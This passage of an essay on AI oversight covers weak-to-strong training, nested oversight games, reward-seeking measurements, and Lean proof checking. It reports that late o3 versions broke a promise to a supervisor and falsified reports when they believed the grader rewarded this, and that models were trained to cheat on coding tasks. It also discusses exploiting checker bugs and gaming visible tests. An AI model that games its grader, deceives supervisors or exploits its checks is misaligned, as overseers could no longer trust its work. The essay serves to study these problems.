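*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The simplest version of this kind of result measures both error and disagreement by squared distance. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 4, the student's error is at most 6.

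This requires that the student be able to learn the correct answers, and that it match the teacher's labels as closely as it can. It must also be able to learn the average of any two sets of answers it could learn. The student then departs from its teacher only where it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A student that departs for another reason, such as a strong habit of its own, doesn't meet the assumptions.

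People could accept the thermoscope's corrections because their own sensations had visibly contradicted each other. An overseer may also contradict itself, for example by preferring whichever of two answers it reads first. If a stronger model gives the same verdict in either order, that is a reason to trust it more on those questions.

But a consistent model may still be following the wrong pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting true answers from a model without correct labels for the task. Some methods search inside the model for a pattern that gives a claim and its denial opposite verdicts, as a pattern that tracks truth should. Others train the model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that it will do as well on hard ones.

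One test by Canavan and colleagues used statements from a fact-checking website. The task was to judge whether each statement was accurate, but most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent in the model and can be just as consistent as truth. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same label, and when some questions had no objective answer. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. The researchers could detect these failures because they had the correct labels. An overseer without labels would have seen a confident, consistent model that often disagreed with it.

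Uneven data causes similar trouble in weak-to-strong training. For example, nearly all the cows in many photo collections stand on grass, so a model can learn to look for grass instead of the cow. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) found that the student's gain depends on how common the exceptions are in the data and how similar the student is to its teacher. Retraining the student with a confidence-based method improved the gains substantially when exceptions were rare, without anyone labeling them. The experiments used images, where people can easily check the answers.

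An overseer could also apply the conditions for extending a temperature scale, by requiring the stronger model to agree with the overseer on easy questions and with other strong models on hard ones. But panels of AI judges have shown that strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they could agree on a wrong answer.

### Chains of overseers

Burns and colleagues tried a short chain in which the smallest model trained a larger one, which trained one larger still, up to the largest. In chess, the chain worked better than having the smallest model train the largest directly, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferred answers.

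Those students had no reason to work against their teachers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) considered a harder case, in which the stronger model tries to defeat its overseer. The researchers had language models of varying ability play four games against one another and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. They used these ratings to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work, where each model that an overseer successfully checks becomes the next overseer.

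The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. The table gives the estimated chance that a whole chain succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
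| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for Debate is less impressive than it looks. The chances of success generally fall further as the gap in ability between evaluator and model widens.

Splitting a wide gap into steps can help if overseers have an advantage over opponents of equal ability. Suppose the advantage is worth 400 points and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. Suppose also that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. If the overseer checks the final model directly, it is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each contest is even and the chain succeeds 25% of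 the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 33%, which is the best possible result. With eight steps, the chain's success rate drops to 27% because there are more chances to fail. If overseers had no advantage, splitting the gap would not help.

Engels and colleagues measured single contests and multiplied the results, so nobody has observed a complete chain. They note that the outcome of one step might affect the next. The games are also much simpler than real supervision, and the models in them are now old.

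The same multiplication applies to any property people want to preserve. Suppose honesty carries over from each model to the next with probability 0.95. The chance that it survives ten links is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and after twenty links it is about 0.36. For honesty to survive ten links 95% of the time, each link would have to preserve it about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation works even if the links aren't independent, as long as 0.95 is the chance that a link holds when all the earlier ones have held. But nobody has measured that chance for honesty, and it could easily fall as the models get stronger.

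Errors accumulate less in a chain of thermometers, because small independent errors partly cancel. A chain of models can also recover some lost accuracy, because each new model brings its own knowledge, much as fresh water improved each round of Fahrenheit's mixing experiment. Honesty is harder to recover this way, because a stronger model may understand honesty better without being any more honest.

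Checking every new model from outside the chain would make success much more likely. Suppose the check catches 80% of failures and never rejects a sound model, and that people retrain and recheck any model it rejects. Of every 100 models they check, 95 are sound, and the check misses one of the five failures. About 99% of the models that pass are therefore sound, and the chance of success over ten links rises from 0.60 to 0.90. If the check has the same blind spots as the overseers, though, it may catch almost no failures, and the chance would stay at about 0.60.

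### Models that respond to their grader

Checking an instrument can change it. For example, handling probably wore down the BIPM's platinum cylinders. Unlike the cylinders, a trained model might change in ways that help it pass the next check, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

The *grader* is the program or model that gives the scores. Developers want it to reward good behaviour, but a model can earn high scores in at least two ways. It can learn to do what the developers intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

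Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, call the tendency to follow the grader *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from *reward-hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. In a well-known example of reward-hacking, a boat in a video game spun in circles to collect points. The program steering it had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as the developers wanted.

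Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed its grader wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). Models can doubt claims about the grader that appear in their instructions, so the researchers trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the grader preferred and what someone else preferred, but not how any AI model behaved.

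Suppose there are two equally good ways to write a piece of code, A and B. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers A and OpenAI's leaders prefer B, while a second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses A:

grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

If the first copy uses A 70% of the time and the second uses it 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leaders would have a negative gap. The documents must also describe somebody else's opposing preference, because a model that read only about the grader's might adopt it assuming that users wanted the same thing.

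The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

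They then tried honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
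|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

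To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had led them to cheat on coding tasks. For one, the average gap on a coding-style choice rose from 33 points in the original model to 86. For the other, it rose only from 2 to 15.

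The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after a similar kind of training. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret for this reason.

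### Can varied training and testing solve this?

Developers can train a model on many kinds of tasks, with graders that make different mistakes, so that exploiting one grader's quirks earns little reward. They can also change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's behaviour changes, much as Regnault varied the glass in his thermometers and compared the readings. Højmark and colleagues' honesty experiment does this by changing what the grader rewards, which shouldn't affect whether an honest model keeps its promise.

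Testing under varied conditions clearly helps, since it exposed a difference between the early and late versions of o3 that a single condition would have hidden. The benefit of varied training is less clear. *Physics of RL* argues from a simplified mathematical model that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 kinds of tasks, and the graders for two of them reward the wrong thing. A trick that works on one kind of task earns rewards only there. Doing what the developers intend earns rewards on 98 kinds, and working out what the graders reward and doing that earns them on all 100. The variety of tasks makes the narrow trick nearly worthless, but reward-seeking still earns the most. If the developers fixed the two faulty graders, reward-seeking and the intended behaviour would earn the same, so the rewards still wouldn't favour the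 intended behaviour.

Training against bad behaviour may also leave its source in place. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model with several patterns of behaviour, each for different conditions. Training can change which pattern appears without altering the patterns, so a model can do well in training and still behave badly elsewhere. The demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help replace such arguments with data.

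For now, the grader gap is probably most dependable for comparing versions of one model during training. If the invented documents make the grader's wishes more believable than the leaders', that bias should affect the early and late versions similarly and largely cancel. The comparison can show that a model has become more reward-seeking, but it is less reliable for judging how reward-seeking the model was at the start. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the method will keep working, because more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

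## Checks on AI work that need no second judge

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof step by step, and the proof won't change because it is being tested, as a model's behaviour may if the model recognises the test. A proof checker is therefore the closest thing in AI practice to metrology's *primary method*, which needs no reference standard of the same quantity. People can also check AI work by running a program or comparing an answer with an expert's. Each of these can serve as an *independent anchor*, a check whose errors don't share a cause with the model's errors.

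### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the *kernel* has to check every proof before Lean accepts it. A mistake outside the kernel, whether in the rest of Lean or in the AI model that wrote the proof, should therefore lead Lean to reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem.

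The kernel works with expressions, and every expression has a *type*. The expression 6 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. Suppose h is an earlier theorem that n² is even whenever a number n is even, and e is a proof that 6 is even. Then h applied to 6 and e is an expression of type "6² is even". If the author replaces e with a proof that 8 is even, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the expression. A long proof is a very large expression, and the kernel checks it with the same few rules whether a professor or an AI model wrote it.

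An author can skip a step with the keyword *sorry* or assume something as an extra axiom, so readers also have to look for these.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, describes what this kind of checking can find. A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them takes up about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 people. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines.

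Most of the errors found in the published arguments were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. In 34 places, the agents' proof had to depart from the published record in a way Axiom considered noteworthy. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report taking a different route around the problem. This is epistemic iteration, because the agents used the published proof as their guide and their result then corrected it.

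### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

The kernel can establish that a proof matches a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

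In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but the kernel should reject any attempted proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be harder to notice. If the author excluded zero but wrote n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would be true, and Fermat proved that case.

Axiom's theorem is much harder to read than Fermat's. Its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. According to Xena, nobody its writer has met claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's agents managed to prove the theorem.

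That is good evidence against only some mistakes. If a faulty definition left an exceptional group off the list, the theorem would be false, and the agents could not have proved it with a sound kernel. But if a definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and it would be trivial if the definition of "exceptional" fitted every group. Also proving the converse, that every group on the list is simple, would catch most definitions that let in too many groups.

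Sometimes the Lean file proves a different result from the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of those files do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the file proved the main theorem, but someone who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

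The written proof and the Lean proof can also differ when the theorem is the same. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two do not correspond in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. The theorem doesn't depend on the written proof, because the kernel has checked a complete argument for it. But someone studying the written proof can't assume that each step is right just because the Lean version passed.

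The best protection is to keep the part that people must read short. Anthropic reports that when its agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A wrong intermediate statement would have done little harm, because Lean's kernel would still have required a valid proof of the goal. To know what the proof's 13 million lines establish, a person has to understand only the goal statement and the standard definitions it uses.

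Lean's manual describes a tool called comparator. Someone writes the statement separately on a trusted computer, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves that statement and not a tampered version. It can't detect whether that person wrote the wrong statement. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the statements are faithful.

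### Who checks the kernel?

The kernel is also a program, and it has had faults. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false". A kernel that accepts a contradiction must have a fault, so no second opinion was needed. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

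Lean's users guard against such faults by running proofs through separately written checkers, much as the committee for thermometry wants at least two independent realisations of a primary method. This time, however, a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, also accepted the proof. It did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated fault let the bad expression through. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its programmers had copied the kernel's method for that kind of definition.

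In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that outside checkers are not worth the effort. Paulson, who created another proof assistant, Isabelle, knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. His complaint is fair, but such cases would also be missing if kernels almost never accept false proofs. De Moura replies that the disproof needed two distinct bugs, and the one in nanoda had already been fixed in its newest version.

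The more serious worry is that someone will search for faults deliberately. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million accidentally flawed proofs. But someone who knows both faults can write a proof that exploits them together, however rarely they would coincide by chance. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

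Lean's developers responded by using the old kernel to help build better ones. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude models wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof. People can now use con-leche to recheck proofs that the official kernel accepted, and they did this in November 2026 for the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

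The argument is circular in the same harmless way as the correction of the air thermometer. A fault in the official kernel would matter only if it happened to hide a mistake in the proof about con-leche. The proof does not cover faults in the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

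### What passing the tests leaves open

Most software has no proof of correctness, so programmers test it by running it. When an AI agent reconstructs the source code of an old video game, for example, someone can compile the new code and compare the result byte by byte with the released game. An exact match shows that the two programs behave alike on the same machine. It doesn't show that the agent's names and comments reflect what the original programmers intended, and the copy will contain any bugs that were in the original.

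An exact match is rarely possible, so programmers usually run a limited number of tests. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass 1,000 tests 37% of the time and 3,000 tests 5% of the time. So even thousands of passes can't rule out a rare fault. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the program's author couldn't see them. An agent with access to the tests can write a program that handles those inputs and little else.

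A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. De Moura gives the example of zlib, a widely used data compression library that an AI model rewrote in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests. The model then proved that compressing any data under about a gigabyte, at any setting, and decompressing the result gives back the original.

No number of tests could establish that, but the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A program that copied the data unchanged would satisfy the theorem, and a single test comparing file sizes would reveal the problem.

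Automatic checks can also reject correct work. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. In a problem about a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6). The official answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity with the top and bottom multiplied by √6. The grading software compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model zero. On the two benchmarks that relied on such software, the physicists attributed 88 of the 130 cases they examined to the grader and only three to the model.

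### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems with numerical answers. The researchers had considered using an AI judge to compare formulas, but decided that it would introduce errors of its own. Instead, they gave the models values for the quantities in each problem, so that the answer was a decimal number or a list of whole numbers that nobody could easily guess.

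OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. Its score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They looked again and consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

Here an instrument, Astra, corrected its standard, the answer key, much as the thermoscope once corrected judgments of temperature made by touch. The answer key was good enough to show that Astra was usually right, so its disagreements with the key were worth investigating. The physicists didn't have to rely on Astra to settle them, because they could redo the calculations. That makes this a safer case of iteration than the electron microscope, whose finest images no optical microscope could confirm. For the same reason, the case doesn't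 show what people should do when a model disagrees with them about work they can't redo.

A model that finds a fault may still fail to correct it. In one of the chemistry reports that Lavinda altered, the ingredient amounts no longer fitted the scale of the experiment. ChatGPT identified this only after the user said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. Even then, it kept a conclusion from its earlier calculation that no longer held. It also questioned the unaltered report, though it still calculated the yield correctly. A model's objection to an answer key is a reason to recheck the key, and any new answer has to come from that recheck.

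Rechecking only the problems where the model and the answer key disagree introduces its own bias. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the key is wrong on 10 of them. The model is right on 8 of those 10 and makes the same mistake as the key on the other 2. It is also right on 85 of the remaining 90, so it scores 87 against the original key. If experts recheck the 13 disagreements, they will correct 8 entries in the key and raise the score to 95, but the model is really right on only 93. As with panels of AI judges, shared mistakes stay hidden unless someone also rechecks the answers that matched.

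This bias affects four of the six benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues examined, because on those four they looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Across all six benchmarks, they traced 194 of 308 apparent errors to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to grading and 19 to the model. Those proportions help explain why answers lose marks, but they don't measure how many wrong answers are marked correct.

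The audit of the CritPt benchmark was stricter. The official answers were not available, so the physicists worked out their own for 56 of its problems, regardless of what the model had answered. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on these problems with their original wording, compared with its published score of 32.3% on a larger set of 70. An AI judge marked the answers in the new evaluation, but it only had to decide whether two answers were equivalent.

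The models that Chandra and colleagues tested were unlikely to match the answer key's wrong numbers by chance, but they could have matched them by making the same mistake. Some of the physicists had used AI tools when solving their own problems. Models also copy errors from common sources. In a problem about black holes in four dimensions, both Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper about black holes in five. The key exposed that mistake because one of the paper's authors had done the new calculation. A physicist who had relied on an AI model might have put the five-dimensional answer in the key.

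### What makes one check stronger than another?

Hongmin Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, compares ways of using AI in science partly by whether their evaluators are independent, reliable and grounded in the world. The table applies these three standards to the checks above:

| Check | Independent of the model? | Reliable? | In contact with the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
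| Lean's kernel | Yes, unless the model searches for bugs in it | Very, for the statement as written | No |
| Program tests | Yes, if the model can't see or alter them | For inputs like those tested | Yes, but only with the program's behaviour |
| Corrected physics key | Less so if experts used AI or rechecked only disagreements | Better after each correction, but shared mistakes remain | Only through accepted theory |

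Lean's kernel is the strongest of the three checks for mathematics, even though it uses no observations of the world, because a theorem makes no claim about the world. Observations matter for claims about nature, because an AI could match every answer in a physics answer key and still be wrong about what an experiment would find if the theory behind the problems were wrong.

A check can also meet all three standards and still be cited for a claim it doesn't support. Li guards against this by pairing each result with a stronger claim that it doesn't justify. For example, a program that passes its tests satisfies the stated requirements, but this alone doesn't explain how anything works. The same rule would rule out citing the zlib theorem as proof that the program compresses well, or a Lean file as proof of a theorem it doesn't state.

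### From checkable work to honesty and intentions

These checks can show whether some of a model's statements are true. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, anyone with the code can run them again. But a false report could be a lie or a mistake, and rerunning the tests won't show which. A record of o3's actions could show that it broke a promise, but not whether it did so to please its grader.

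More behavioural tests don't remove this difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It adds that readers should consider the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence on whether the model recognises evaluations. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because the steps in a proof don't change after it has been checked.

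Testing an AI judge on work with known answers may not show whether to trust it on work without them, because the judge may use different abilities for the two. It can mark a sum by doing the sum itself, and a proof by looking for an invalid step. Neither method helps it decide whether a model's account of its own motives is honest. A perfect record on sums would then be like Wedgwood's four degrees of overlap, which left most of the scale unchecked whether or not they were accurate.

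Researchers can test part of this extrapolation by hiding answers they already have. For example, they could choose a judge for its accuracy in mathematics, then measure how well it marks physics before showing it any physics answers. Canavan and colleagues ran a similar test with easy-to-hard training, which did not work reliably. A good result would be encouraging, but researchers can only run such an experiment if they can check the answers in both subjects, and questions with definite answers may have more in common with one another than with questions about honesty.

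There is also evidence about solving problems, a different task from judging them. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress and fully solved none of the problems, although GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 90% on most of the corrected benchmarks. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a good question and found a version of it that can be solved. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, but Chandra and colleagues couldn't quantify this and acknowledge that other researchers may have found otherwise.
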